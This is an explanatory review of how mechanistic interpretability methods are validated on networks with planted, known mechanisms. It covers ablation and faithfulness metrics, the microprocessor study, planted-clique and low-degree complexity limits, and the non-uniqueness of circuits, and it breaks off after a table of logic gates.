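# Validating mechanism-discovery methods against models with planted ground truth

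## Why interpretability methods are tested on networks with a known mechanism

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network turns its inputs into its outputs. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic, and an automatic training process sets its adjustable numbers, called weights. A mechanism is the internal computation that produces a behaviour, whether described as a set of represented properties, a group of parts that work together or an algorithm. As Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), developers design the training process but do not need to understand the mechanisms it produces, and almost never do.

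Researchers have many methods for finding mechanisms in networks but have had more trouble showing that the methods work, because they don't already know the correct mechanism of an ordinary network. One remedy is to build a network or synthetic dataset whose mechanism the builder at least partly knows in advance, and test whether a method finds it. Such a network or dataset is a planted model.

### The parts of a transformer

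Most of this research concerns transformers, the architecture behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. At each token position it keeps a running list of numbers, the residual stream, and every layer adds something to that list. Leaving out some rescaling steps, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the work of layer $\ell$ as

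$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

Here $h$ is the residual stream. "Attn" is a set of attention heads, which move information between positions. A head might copy a name from the start of a sentence to the end. "MLP" stands for multi-layer perceptron, a block that transforms each position separately, for example by adding information about France where the text mentions Paris. Activations are the numbers that a particular input produces inside the network. Since every part adds its output to the same stream, a researcher can change one part's contribution and see how this affects the prediction.

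A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French". Researchers usually model a feature as a direction $\phi$ in activation space and measure its strength as $\phi^\top h$, where $h$ is the activation vector. Barez and colleagues treat this as a useful approximation, with good evidence for some concepts and counterexamples for others.

A network may also represent more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. For example, it could represent three features as directions 120 degrees apart in a plane. The directions cannot all be perpendicular, so a reading of one feature also picks up half the strength of each of the others, with the sign reversed. This interference does little harm as long as few features are active at once.

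The most popular tool for pulling such features apart is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small network that learns to rebuild activations from a few active units. Each unit is a latent, with its own learned direction, and one latent might become active only on the names of cities. The collected directions form a dictionary $D$. For an activation $h$ the autoencoder computes a list of latent strengths $z$, and training makes

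$$\lVert h - Dz \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

small on average. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction and the second penalises total latent activity. The constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between them.

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that a researcher claims carries out a particular behaviour. The standard small example is the induction circuit, which continues repeated sequences. Given A B C A B, it predicts C. One attention head writes information about the previous token at every position, so the position of C contains information about B. A second head, working at the final B, uses this information to find the position of C and copies C forward.

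### Interventions on activations

Researchers test whether a component matters by replacing its activation, which is called ablation. For example, the language model GPT-2 completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". Zero ablation sets an attention head's output on this sentence to zero. Mean ablation replaces it with the head's average output over many sentences of the same form. Resample ablation replaces it with the head's output on one other sentence, such as the same sentence with Gary, Nora and Naomi in place of John, Mary and John.

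The choice of ablation method affects what the experiment tests. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) explain in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that mean and resample ablation remove only the information that varies across the sentences (which names appear) and keep what stays constant (that a name should come next). Zero ablation removes both, and it can push the network into states it never enters in normal use.

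Ablation also gives the usual score for a whole circuit. The researcher ablates everything outside the circuit and measures how much of the full model's output survives, a quantity known as faithfulness. For the sentence about John and Mary, one common version compares the scores (logits) that the network assigns to the two names:

$$100 \times \frac{F_{\text{Mary}} - F_{\text{John}}}{M_{\text{Mary}} - M_{\text{John}}},$$

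where $M$ is the intact model and $F$ the model with everything outside the circuit ablated. A value of 100 means that the circuit alone preserves the whole preference for "Mary".

An interchange intervention runs the model on one input while giving chosen components the values they take on another. This is the same operation as resample ablation, except that the researcher predicts a specific new output. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and the hypothesis is that one component holds the sum of the first two. The researcher runs the network on 1, 2, 3 but gives that component the value it has on 4, 5, 6. If the hypothesis is right, the output should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. The same logic applies to language. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of moving activations from a prompt about the capital of Italy into one about the capital of France, and checking whether the output changes from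 "Paris" to "Rome".

### Good scores for wrong answers

All of these measures are indirect. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues argue in *INTERPBENCH* (2024) that validating a procedure for checking circuits requires testing whether it can separate true circuits from false ones, and that nobody knows the true circuits of the models of interest.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) showed that a good score does not have to reflect learned computation. They trained sparse autoencoders on several Pythia language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. A language model then wrote a short explanation of what activated each autoencoder latent, and the researchers scored the explanation by how well the language model could use it to identify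 the tokens that activated the latent. In the largest model they studied, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. A control in which each token received new random numbers every time it occurred scored near chance, which shows that the test does not give everything a high score.

Unlike the trained model's latents, those from the random networks mostly responded to one or a few tokens and did not become more abstract in later layers. Heap and colleagues acknowledge that the autoencoders may have described the random networks correctly, since even random weights preserve much of the text's structure. The scores were therefore a fair measure of whether a latent is easy to describe, but poor evidence that training had produced it.

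Miller and colleagues found that the ablation procedures of seven earlier studies all differed from one another, and that a circuit's faithfulness score could shift considerably with the choice of procedure. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether the score ranks circuits correctly, using pairs of equally large circuits that four automatic discovery methods had proposed for ordinary language models. In 13.2% to 24.4% of the pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the higher faithfulness score was worse at reproducing the model's answers on new prompts.

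Their measure of "worse" also relies on resample ablation, so on ordinary models the result is a disagreement between two indirect measures. The result is harder to dismiss when the mechanism is known. Geng and colleagues repeated the comparison on tasks from InterpBench, a set of small transformers that Gupta and colleagues trained to contain known circuits. Each pair consisted of the known circuit and an altered circuit of the same size. On one task, faithfulness measured with zero ablation misranked 71.7% of these pairs. The circuits it wrongly favoured matched the model's answers 61 percentage points less often, on average, than the circuits ranked below them. With resample ablation, faithfulness misranked only 1.1% of the pairs on the same task. A researcher who used only zero ablation and didn't know the true circuit would have had little reason to suspect that the rankings were wrong.

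*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects false positives from AI research and recommends comparing every finding with the same analysis of a randomised network. Its title refers to a similar false positive in a 2009 neuroscience experiment. Researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found regions whose activity apparently predicted the emotions in the pictures. They had run a very large number of statistical tests without correcting for multiple comparisons.

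Comparison with a randomised network is easy to run and catches many errors, but only those where a method finds a mechanism that isn't there, because a randomised network has no learned mechanism. Measuring how often a method misses or distorts a real mechanism requires a network that contains a known one.

### Three things a method may be asked to find

What counts as the right answer depends on what the method is supposed to recover.

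The ground truth for feature directions is a list of vectors, along with the strength of each feature on every input. For a side experiment, Heap and colleagues drew 10,000 samples of three feature strengths, mostly small, and multiplied each sample by the same random matrix to get two-dimensional data. The three columns of the matrix are the true directions. A tester can measure the angle between each learned latent and the nearest true direction, and check whether the latent is active on the right inputs.

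When the ground truth is a circuit's components and connections, the answer key marks each part of the network as inside or outside the circuit, and the tester counts correct inclusions, omissions and false inclusions. The key's level of detail may not match the level required for a test. InterpBench marks whole components, but Geng and colleagues needed a list of connections. They found that copying the connections from the published diagram could leave out contributions that the original circuit preserved, so they kept every outgoing connection of each marked component and then checked that the outputs agreed.

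**The algorithm and its variables.** This key consists of a program and a map from each variable in the program to the place in the network that holds it. For the network that adds three numbers, the program has an intermediate variable $s = a + b$, and the map might assign $s$ to a particular MLP block. The tester performs the same interchange interventions on the program and the network and compares the outputs.

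Success at one of these does not guarantee success at the others. A sparse autoencoder can find the correct directions without showing which of them affect the output. Someone with a correct list of components still has to work out what they compute, and their guess may be far off. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small transformer that learned modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock face). People might do such sums with ordinary carrying, but the network used a method based on Fourier transforms, which researchers understood only in retrospect.

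### A precedent from neuroscience

Neuroscientists face the same difficulty with brains, and the best-known attempt to avoid it used a computer chip. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, studied the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I and the Atari video game system, as if it were a nervous system. Engineers understand this chip at every level, from single transistors through adders and registers to the cycle of fetching and executing instructions. An earlier project had photographed the silicon and reconstructed the wiring of all 3,510 transistors accurately enough to run the original games in simulation. Jonas and Kording could therefore record the activity of the whole simulated chip and damage any part of it. They used the start-up of three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours.

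"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" first analyzed the chip's wiring diagram. An algorithm for finding cell types sorted the transistors into several classes, although the chip has only one physical type. The study then used lesions, the counterpart of ablation, forcing each transistor permanently on and checking whether each game still drew its first frame. Damage to 1,565 transistors had no effect, while 1,560 were essential to all three games, 200 to two games, and 186 to only one. (The published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.) The transistors in the last group perform simple operations that are not specific to any game, so it would be a mistake to call some of them "Donkey Kong transistors".

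Recordings of the chip's activity were no better a guide to how it works. Some transistors, like neurons in the visual system, switched at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the latest pixel, but the ones that Jonas and Kording displayed had no direct role in setting brightness. Activity averaged over regions of the chip showed brain-like rhythms, which were by-products of the computation. Granger causality, which infers influence from whether one signal helps to predict another, correctly identified some links, such as the one from the registers to the accumulator (the register that holds results of arithmetic). But it also indicated communication between two independent parts of the instruction decoder, and in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. Compressing all the activity into six components revealed the clock and the signal that switches between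 reading and writing memory. These are real parts of the design, but finding them explains little about how the chip processes information.

Jonas and Kording concluded that the methods found real structure but fell far short of the layered account that an engineering student learns, and that more data would not have helped. Some of the failure came from the experiment, because a game exercises many functions at once. They thought they would have learned far more from lesions if they could have controlled exactly which code the chip was running. They also had no numerical score for understanding and judged the results against textbook knowledge. They advised scepticism about generalising from processors to brains, but saw little reason to expect the same methods to work better on brains. They proposed routinely testing analysis methods on systems with a known design.

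### The order of work

The chip was a ready-made test, but researchers mostly have to build their own for neural networks. They should first check that the mechanism can be recovered at all. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* stresses identifiability, the property that the available observations allow only one answer, apart from harmless differences such as the order in which features are listed. If several answers fit equally well, or if finding the right one would take an impossible amount of computing, a failed test doesn't show that the method is bad. Researchers then build the network, either by writing the weights directly or by training it towards a chosen mechanism. They have to verify that it uses this mechanism, because a trained network can give correct outputs in some other way, and the method would then be scored against the wrong answer. They should run and score the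 method only after this check. Finally, they use the score to infer something about ordinary networks, though researchers disagree about how strong an inference it supports.

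## Checking whether hidden structure can be found at all

A good method can fail because the evidence is ambiguous or because the method would need too much computation. Statisticians and computer scientists have studied both limits in random graphs and random matrices with hidden structure, which are much simpler than neural networks.

### Detection and degrees of recovery

A planted problem involves two probability distributions. The planted distribution $\mathbb{P}$ generates data that contain a hidden structure, and the null distribution $\mathbb{Q}$ generates similar data without one. In the best-known example, called planted clique, $\mathbb{Q}$ generates a graph of $n$ vertices (points), where a separate fair coin flip decides whether an edge joins each pair. $\mathbb{P}$ generates a graph the same way, then adds every missing edge among $k$ randomly chosen vertices, so that they form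 a clique, a set in which every pair is joined. The analyst sees the graph and knows $n$, $k$ and the procedure, but not which vertices form the clique.

Detection means deciding which of the two distributions a graph came from. Wein (2025), in *Computational Complexity of Statistics*, counts a test as successful if its two error rates vanish together as the graph grows:

$$\Pr_{\mathbb{P}}(\text{answer is "null"}) + \Pr_{\mathbb{Q}}(\text{answer is "planted"}) \to 0.$$

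Recovery means identifying the hidden vertices. Wu and Xu (2018), in *Statistical Problems with Planted Structures*, set out the usual three grades. Partial recovery, which they call correlated recovery, only has to beat random guessing by a fixed margin. If the hidden structure divides the vertices into two equal groups, misplacing 45% of them is good enough, because guessing would misplace half. Almost exact recovery allows mistakes, but their number as a fraction of the hidden set must shrink to zero as $n$ grows. Exact recovery means identifying every vertex correctly with probability approaching 1.

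A method that recovers a planted clique exactly can also be used to detect one. As Wein explains, the analyst runs the method, checks whether the vertices it returns are all linked to each other, and answers "planted" if they are. This works because a graph without a planted clique almost never contains a clique of the planted size, and because a proposed clique is easy to check. Proposed circuits are much harder to check. Geng and colleagues found that faithfulness scores can rank an altered circuit above the true one.

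### The planted clique, worked through

Random graphs contain some cliques by accident. There are $\binom{n}{k}$ sets of $k$ vertices, and each set is a clique only if all $k(k-1)/2$ of its coin flips come up the right way. The expected number of accidental cliques is therefore

$$E_k = \binom{n}{k}\, 2^{-k(k-1)/2}.$$

Since $\binom{n}{k}$ is at most $n^k$, $\log_2 E_k$ is at most $k\log_2 n - k(k-1)/2$. This bound turns negative when $k$ passes roughly $2\log_2 n$, which is about 40 for a million vertices. The full formula puts the change a little earlier. A graph of that size has about 130 accidental cliques of 33 vertices on average, but fewer than one in two thousand such graphs would have one of 34.

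Accidental cliques matter because nothing distinguishes them from a planted clique of the same size. Whichever clique of size $k$ was planted, the remaining coin flips were equally likely to produce this graph. So if $k$ is 30, the planted clique is one of about $4 \times 10^{16}$ equally likely candidates, and more computing doesn't help identify it. Once $k$ is too large for accidental cliques of that size to occur, the graph determines which clique was planted. The value of $k$ where this begins is the information limit.

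Counting arguments of this kind don't always locate the limit exactly. Wu and Xu analyze a noisy matrix that hides two groups of equal size, with a signal of strength $\mu$. Counting the $2^n$ possible divisions shows that recovery is possible when $\mu$ exceeds $2\sqrt{\ln 2}$, about 1.67, but the true limit is 1. The count treats the divisions as unrelated, although similar divisions tend to fit the noise equally well.

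Knowing that a unique answer exists doesn't make it easy to find. A graph of a million vertices has about $10^{192}$ sets of 40 vertices. Computer scientists usually call an algorithm fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$. Exhaustive search for a clique is slower than polynomial time.

The simplest fast method counts the edges at each vertex. In a graph of $n = 1{,}000{,}000$ vertices where a coin flip decides each edge, an ordinary vertex has about 500,000 edges, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{n}/2 = 500$. Planting a clique of $k$ vertices gives each of its members only about $k/2$ more edges, because about half of the edges within the clique already existed.

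| Clique size $k$ | Accidental cliques expected | Extra edges per clique vertex, in standard deviations | Situation when $n$ = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | $4 \times 10^{16}$ | 0.03 | Data do not determine the clique |
| 100 | fewer than $10^{-1000}$ | 0.1 | Data determine it, but known fast methods do not reach it |
| 1,000 | practically none | 1 | The better fast methods find it |
| 10,000 | practically none | 10 | Counting edges at each vertex finds it |

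Among a million vertices, a few will have an edge count about five standard deviations above average by chance. A clique vertex stands out from them only when the clique size $k$ is several thousand, or on the order of $\sqrt{n \log n}$ for a graph with $n$ vertices.

Better methods combine the evidence from many vertices and remove the logarithm. One such method uses a matrix $A$ with $+1$ for each linked pair, $-1$ for each unlinked pair, and zeros on the diagonal. For a vector $u$ that is 1 on the clique and 0 elsewhere, $u^\top A u / \lVert u \rVert^2$ equals $k-1$. In a purely random graph, the largest value that any vector achieves is of order $\sqrt{n}$, so a clique well above this size gives a larger value than chance would. The vector that achieves the largest value is the leading eigenvector of $A$, which a computer can find quickly.

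Researchers have been reducing the constant factor that "of order $\sqrt{n}$" leaves out. Kunisky and Mao (2026), in *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted $\Theta(\sqrt{n})$-cliques*, cite a 2015 algorithm that recovers cliques of $0.61\sqrt{n}$ vertices in little more than the time it takes to read the graph. Their own algorithm recovers cliques of $0.332\sqrt{n}$ vertices in about $n^{2.37}$ steps. In a graph with a million vertices, these cliques have about 610 and 332 vertices.

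Still smaller cliques take longer to find. An algorithm can guess a few clique vertices and keep only the vertices linked to all of them. Each correct guess halves the graph but leaves the clique almost whole. For a clique of 100 in a million vertices, Kunisky and Mao's bounds come to about $n^{4.2}$ steps, or $10^{25}$ before constants and slowly growing factors, compared with $10^{12}$ for reading the whole table. The computational limit is therefore gradual. Strictly, it applies to cliques that become negligible relative to $\sqrt{n}$ as the graph grows, and no polynomial-time algorithm is known for those.

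### Low-degree polynomials as evidence

Even when no algorithm is known, one may still exist that nobody has found. Proving that none exists would settle the P versus NP question, so researchers instead prove that large families of algorithms fail. The most widely used family is low-degree polynomials.

Let $Y_{ij}$ be 1 if vertices $i$ and $j$ share an edge and 0 otherwise. The total number of edges, $\sum_{i<j} Y_{ij}$, is a polynomial of degree 1. The number of triangles, $\sum_{i<j<l} Y_{ij}Y_{il}Y_{jl}$, has degree 3. The standard measure of how well polynomials $f$ of degree at most $D$ can detect the planted structure is their advantage,

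$$\text{Adv}_{\le D} = \max_{f} \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\mathbb{P}} f - \mathbb{E}_{\mathbb{Q}} f}{\sqrt{\text{Var}_{\mathbb{Q}} f}},$$

which compares the shift that the structure causes with the size of random fluctuations. A clique of 100 in a million vertices adds about 2,500 edges to a total whose standard deviation is about 354,000, so for the edge count the ratio is only 0.007. For a clique of 10,000 it is about 71. If the advantage stays bounded as $n$ grows, no polynomial of that degree separates the two distributions reliably.

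Researchers usually try to rule out degrees somewhat above $\log n$, because many strong algorithms are roughly polynomials of about that degree. Suppose a planted structure gives an $n \times n$ matrix one eigenvalue of 1.1, while all the others lie between $-1$ and 1. Raising the matrix to a high even power $m$ and summing its diagonal makes the large eigenvalue stand out, since $1.1^{m}$ eventually exceeds $n$ and the other eigenvalues together contribute less than $n$. For a million rows, $m$ must be about 145. The sum is a polynomial of degree $m$ in the matrix entries, and the required $m$ grows like $\log n$.

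The results for planted clique agree with the experience of algorithm designers. Wein reports that if $k$ grows like $n^a$ with $a$ below 1/2, polynomials of degree up to nearly $(\log n)^2$ cannot detect the clique even weakly. Their estimates of which vertices belong to the clique are barely better than assigning every vertex the probability $k/n$. If $a$ is above 1/2, degree 1 is enough for detection and a constant degree is enough for recovery.

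These are theorems about polynomials, and extending them to all fast algorithms requires a further assumption that has known exceptions. One exception involves lists of equations such as $x_1 + x_5 + x_9 = 1$, with arithmetic where $1 + 1 = 0$. Low-degree polynomials cannot distinguish a solvable list from one with random right-hand sides unless there are very many equations. Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving linear equations, does so easily, but it fails if a small fraction of the equations are wrong. Samuel Hopkins therefore proposed a careful version of the assumption in 2018, the low-degree conjecture, which covers only symmetric problems where the structure remains detectable after a little random noise. Wein notes that planted clique doesn't strictly meet the noise condition, because one missing edge spoils an exact clique.

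### When detection is easier than recovery

For planted clique, known fast methods for detection and recovery stop working at about the same clique size, but the two limits can differ in other problems. In the planted dense subgraph problem, the hidden vertices are only somewhat more likely than others to share an edge. Suppose 10,000 vertices out of a million link to one another with probability 0.525, and all other pairs link with probability 0.5. The hidden group adds about 1.25 million edges, or 3.5 standard deviations of the total, so counting edges gives fairly strong evidence that the group exists. But each member gains only about 250 edges, half a standard deviation of its own edge count, and the total doesn't show which vertices are members.

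Better methods than counting also have trouble. *Low-degree lower bounds via almost orthonormal bases* (Carpentier, Giancola and colleagues, 2025) quotes a result that low-degree recovery is hard when $\lambda k / \sqrt{q(1-q)n}$ is below $e^{-1/2}$, about 0.61. Here $q$ is the ordinary edge probability and $\lambda$ is the increase inside the group. In the example the value is 0.5, which is below the threshold. The theorem describes very large graphs, so it is only a guide for a particular graph of a million vertices.

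*Computational Barriers to Estimation from Low-Degree Polynomials* (Schramm and Wein, 2020) gave the first low-degree evidence for such gaps. Its main example is a noisy $n \times n$ matrix in which entries are raised by $\lambda$ where a hidden set of rows meets the matching columns. If the set contains about $n^{3/4}$ rows, adding up all the matrix entries detects it when $\lambda$ is well above $n^{-1/2}$. Exhaustive search can identify the rows when $\lambda$ is well above $n^{-3/8}$. Known fast methods need $\lambda$ to be about $n^{-1/4}$ to identify them, and the paper proves that below this level low-degree polynomials do no better than a trivial guess.

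In the example just given, part of the gap remains even when the two distributions have the same average. When Schramm and Wein used a null distribution with the same averages and correlations as the planted one, detection became harder, at about $n^{-1/3}$, but was still easier than fast recovery.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends a comparison with randomised networks, which is also a kind of detection. It can show that a trained network differs measurably from a random one. A method can pass this test without finding the right components, and those components may exist even if the method fails to find them.

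### Results from 2026

In 2026 the gap for planted clique remained, but the general argument from low-degree polynomials weakened somewhat. *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Buhai, Hsieh and colleagues, 2025) had already refuted the version of the low-degree conjecture for longer running times. It constructed a symmetric, noise-tolerant problem on which polynomials of very high degree have no advantage, although another algorithm solves it in $n^{O(\log n)}$ steps. The result left open the central question about polynomial time.

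*The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Mao, 2026) gives a counterexample to the conjecture. The construction assigns every vertex a hidden string of bits and computes each edge from the strings of its two endpoints. Any small collection of edges looks exactly like fair coin flips, so polynomials up to a degree well above $\log n$ have zero advantage. But the edges all come from a few simple formulas, and a test that multiplies selected entries and then applies Gaussian elimination detects the resulting dependencies, even after a small constant fraction of edges has changed at random. The test runs in about the time needed to read the graph. Mao developed the construction and proof in discussion with GPT 5.6, and used GPT 6 to speed up the test.

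Low-degree results are still theorems about the many algorithms that polynomials can imitate, and the counterexample does not give a faster way to find cliques. But anyone who extends low-degree results to all fast algorithms now has to explain why the problem lacks algebraic structure that an algorithm could exploit. Mao suggests that a repaired conjecture should exclude problems with such structure, but leaves open how to define it.

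The same caution applies to newer evidence about recovery. In *Algorithmic Contiguity from Low-Degree Heuristic II*, Li (2026) derived the known limits for hidden submatrices and dense subgraphs with a simpler argument than Schramm and Wein's. Li turns a fast recovery method into an unusual detection test, then assumes that the test can't work if low-degree polynomials fail. Schramm and Wein's theorem doesn't need this assumption, but it applies only to low-degree polynomials.

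There is plenty of other evidence that planted clique is hard, including proofs that several further families of algorithms fail. In September 2026 Kunisky and Mao still knew of no polynomial-time algorithm for cliques much smaller than $\sqrt{n}$. In November *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography* (Ghosal, Hair and colleagues, 2026) presented a public-key encryption scheme whose security depends on the difficulty of planted clique and on a second assumption about noisy equations. The scheme requires detection to be hard even for algorithms somewhat slower than polynomial time. Related problems have the same kind of gap. *Spectral recovery of a planted triangle-dense subgraph* (2026) studies a hidden group with unusually many triangles and gives low-degree evidence for a gap between sizes of order $\log n$ and $\sqrt{n}$.

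### What carries over to neural networks

None of these numbers applies directly to a neural network. The figure of $2\log_2 n$ comes from multiplying probabilities of one half, and $\sqrt{n}$ comes from the spread of a sum of $n$ coin flips. Both calculations assume the flips are independent, but trained weights depend on one another in ways nobody can write down as a distribution, whereas Wein's framework assumes that the analyst knows exactly how the data arose. The theory also concerns typical draws from a distribution, and a particular trained network may be much easier or harder than a typical random one.

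The source of uncertainty also differs. Random edges obscure a planted clique, but a researcher with a copy of a neural network has every weight and can calculate its response to any input, so there is no noise to average away. An information limit can still arise if two descriptions of the mechanism fit the network equally well, such as two circuits that both reproduce its answers. A method limited to activations on a sample of text also faces the limits of finite data. Circuits and sparse features each need a separate analysis, with conditions that match the evidence available to the method.

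Unlike the clique analyst, who receives one fixed graph, an interpretability researcher can intervene by choosing inputs or ablating a component, then use the result to decide what to try next. For someone who has all the weights, an ablation adds no information in principle, because the weights already determine its result, but it can save a great deal of computation by isolating one component's effect. Interventions can therefore make a hard problem easy, but they cannot distinguish between two descriptions that predict the same result for every permitted experiment. There is little theory on how much computation interventions save. Wein describes models in which the analyst chooses in advance which edges to inspect, but choices that depend on earlier results remain largely unexplored.

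Detection also depends on how dense the hidden structure is. Carpentier and colleagues report that, for arbitrary subgraphs hidden in a random graph, a gap in detection appears only when the subgraph's density exceeds roughly the logarithm of its number of vertices. Many proposed circuits are sparse, with few connections per component, so an analogy with cliques could make circuit discovery look harder than it is. The analogy is also weak because a circuit's connections differ in strength and perform a computation together.

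Planted models may also be too easy. Hand-written weights may contain exact zeros, repeated values and other regularities that an algebraic shortcut can exploit, much as Gaussian elimination relies on equations being noiseless. A method that depends on such regularities might score perfectly on the planted model but fail on a trained network. One way to check is to add small random changes to the weights, confirm that the network still runs the planted mechanism, and repeat the test.

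The division into impossible, hard and easy cases still applies despite these differences, because it doesn't depend on random graphs. Any search problem can have too little evidence for a unique answer, enough evidence but no method fast enough to use it, or an answer that a fast method finds. The distinction between detecting a mechanism and recovering it also applies, as do the grades of recovery. For example, a method that lists 12 of a circuit's 20 components may have done far better than chance without finding the circuit.

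Testers can use this division without knowing any numerical threshold. On a very small planted model, they can search every candidate circuit up to a given size. If several candidates fit the evidence as well as the planted one, the evidence cannot correct a method that returns one of the others. If only the planted circuit fits, the evidence determines the answer, but a method could still fail on a larger version because the search requires too much computation.

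To show that a case is easy, testers need a method that succeeds on it. Wein similarly argues that, in low-degree theory, showing that polynomials fail in the hard region means little until someone has shown that they succeed in the easy one. Testers can strengthen the planted mechanism, or remove competing structure, until some computationally feasible method finds it from the same evidence. If the method under test still fails on that version, neither insufficient information nor infeasible computation explains the failure.

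## When interventions can single out a planted circuit

By changing activations inside a network, a researcher can rule out explanations that are consistent with its ordinary behaviour. Suppose a small network computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two input bits is 1. One hidden unit, $a$, computes OR (at least one bit is 1), and another, $b$, computes AND (both bits are 1). The output unit might compute "$a$ and not $b$" or "$a$ XOR $b$". These differ only when $a=0$ and $b=1$, which no input produces. The researcher can create this state with an interchange intervention, running the network on the bits 0 and 0 but giving $b$ the value it has on 1 and 1. If the output is 0, the output unit computes "$a$ and not $b$", and if it is 1, the unit computes "$a$ XOR $b$".

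Some ambiguities remain after every possible intervention. If a network calculates a value in one layer and carries it unchanged to the next, replacing it in either layer has the same effect, so either layer is an equally good answer to where the network holds the value. If two units hold the same bit and the output needs only one of them, the smallest circuit that does the task can include either unit, so there is more than one right answer even when the researcher knows exactly what every unit does.

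Some researchers find a circuit first and then interpret it, while others propose an algorithm and look for an alignment, which maps the algorithm's variables to parts of the network. Méloux and colleagues (2025) enumerated every candidate explanation for small networks trained on Boolean functions, so their result does not depend on which explanations a search happens to find. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) summarise their finding that several different circuits, interpretations and alignments can meet the field's current criteria at the same time.

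### Competing circuits in language models

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for the same ambiguity in language models that were not built for the purpose. They studied GPT-2 on indirect object identification, using sentences like the one about John and Mary. Their search method learns which connections to keep. It rewards correct answers from the kept connections alone, and penalises both the number of connections and the reuse of any connection from an earlier run.

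Two runs produced circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 connections, each about 4% of the network. With every other connection set to zero, both circuits ranked the correct name above the incorrect one on 100% of the sentences. They shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of those in either circuit. This overlap is very small, though roughly twice the 46 or so connections that two random sets of these sizes would share. The set of connections common to all the circuits kept shrinking as the collection grew to 20. The search also found a circuit of three connections, and it still found good alternatives when any one of the three was banned.

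These results show that GPT-2 contains many subgraphs that can do the task in isolation, but they are weaker evidence that the intact network uses all of them. The test is coarse, because an answer counts as correct whenever the right name gets a higher probability than the wrong one. Zero ablation can also put a network into states it never normally enters. Removing the first circuit leaves 93% of the second circuit's connections in place, yet accuracy falls to 46.2%, slightly below chance. Either the 96 shared connections are important to both circuits, or the roughly 30,000 connections outside the two circuits interfere once the first circuit is gone.

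Makou and colleagues reached a milder conclusion with a method that does not push circuits to differ. They used ACDC, which removes connections one at a time and keeps those whose removal changes the output by more than a threshold. The task was to continue a repeated sequence, as the induction circuit does. They drew the tokens from four frequency bands and added a control that followed natural token frequencies. Running the search three times per condition on each of five Pythia models gave 75 circuits.

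The circuits' apparent specialisation seems to come from ACDC, which has to select among interchangeable connections and can select differently after a small change in the input. Different token-frequency bands produced different connections, and rare tokens produced larger circuits, but the connections found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In every model above 70 million weights, a core of connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Activations from one band could also replace those from another.

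A finding of no difference is convincing only if the test could have detected one, so Makou and colleagues also trained small transformers to follow two different rules. After one cue, the model had to copy a token from the prompt. After another, it had to ignore the prompt and answer from memory. Ablations confirmed that six of the models used different groups of components for the two rules, and the same analysis then found differences in both structure and function.

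The two studies are compatible. An ordinary search may repeatedly find circuits that share a common core, while a search that penalises overlap can find others that overlap little with that core. Both studies imply that a difference between two circuits is poor evidence that their mechanisms differ.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) takes up the question in its title for groups of neurons small enough to test every subset. The study used two-step questions, such as one that leads from the Eiffel Tower to France and then to Paris. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the first step alone ("which country?"). In three models with one to two billion weights, this made the model prefer the intermediate answer, such as France, in 28 of 32 cases, while replacing the activations of 12 random neurons never did.

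Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of a group of 12 neurons. A few neurons were often enough to change the answer, and in 17 of the 28 cases two groups with no neuron in common could each change it. Such pairs existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the model had only a small preference for the correct answer, but in 4 of the 13 where the preference was larger. Yavuz chose the cutoff between small and larger preferences after seeing some of the data, so this pattern needs another test, but it is plausible because a weak preference is easier to overturn. Activations from an unrelated question also reduced the preference considerably, which suggests that some of the effect came from disruption rather than the transfer of a specific answer.

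Conversely, different tasks can have the same circuit. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared the circuits for six tasks in several models. With one discovery method, the circuits for any two tasks in the Gemma-2 models shared most of their components, and in some cases the circuits for Boolean logic and indirect object identification were identical. Circuits made of individual neurons barely overlapped, except for two closely related tasks. A correct list of attention heads and MLP blocks may therefore be little help in working out what they compute.

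### AND, OR and additive gates

Redundancy is easier to analyse at a single component that receives several inputs. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) based their analysis of discovery methods on three ways a component might combine its inputs. An AND gate needs all of them, an OR gate needs at least one, and an additive gate sums their effects. With two inputs, the outputs are as follows.

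| Active inputs | AND | OR | Additive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Only one | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

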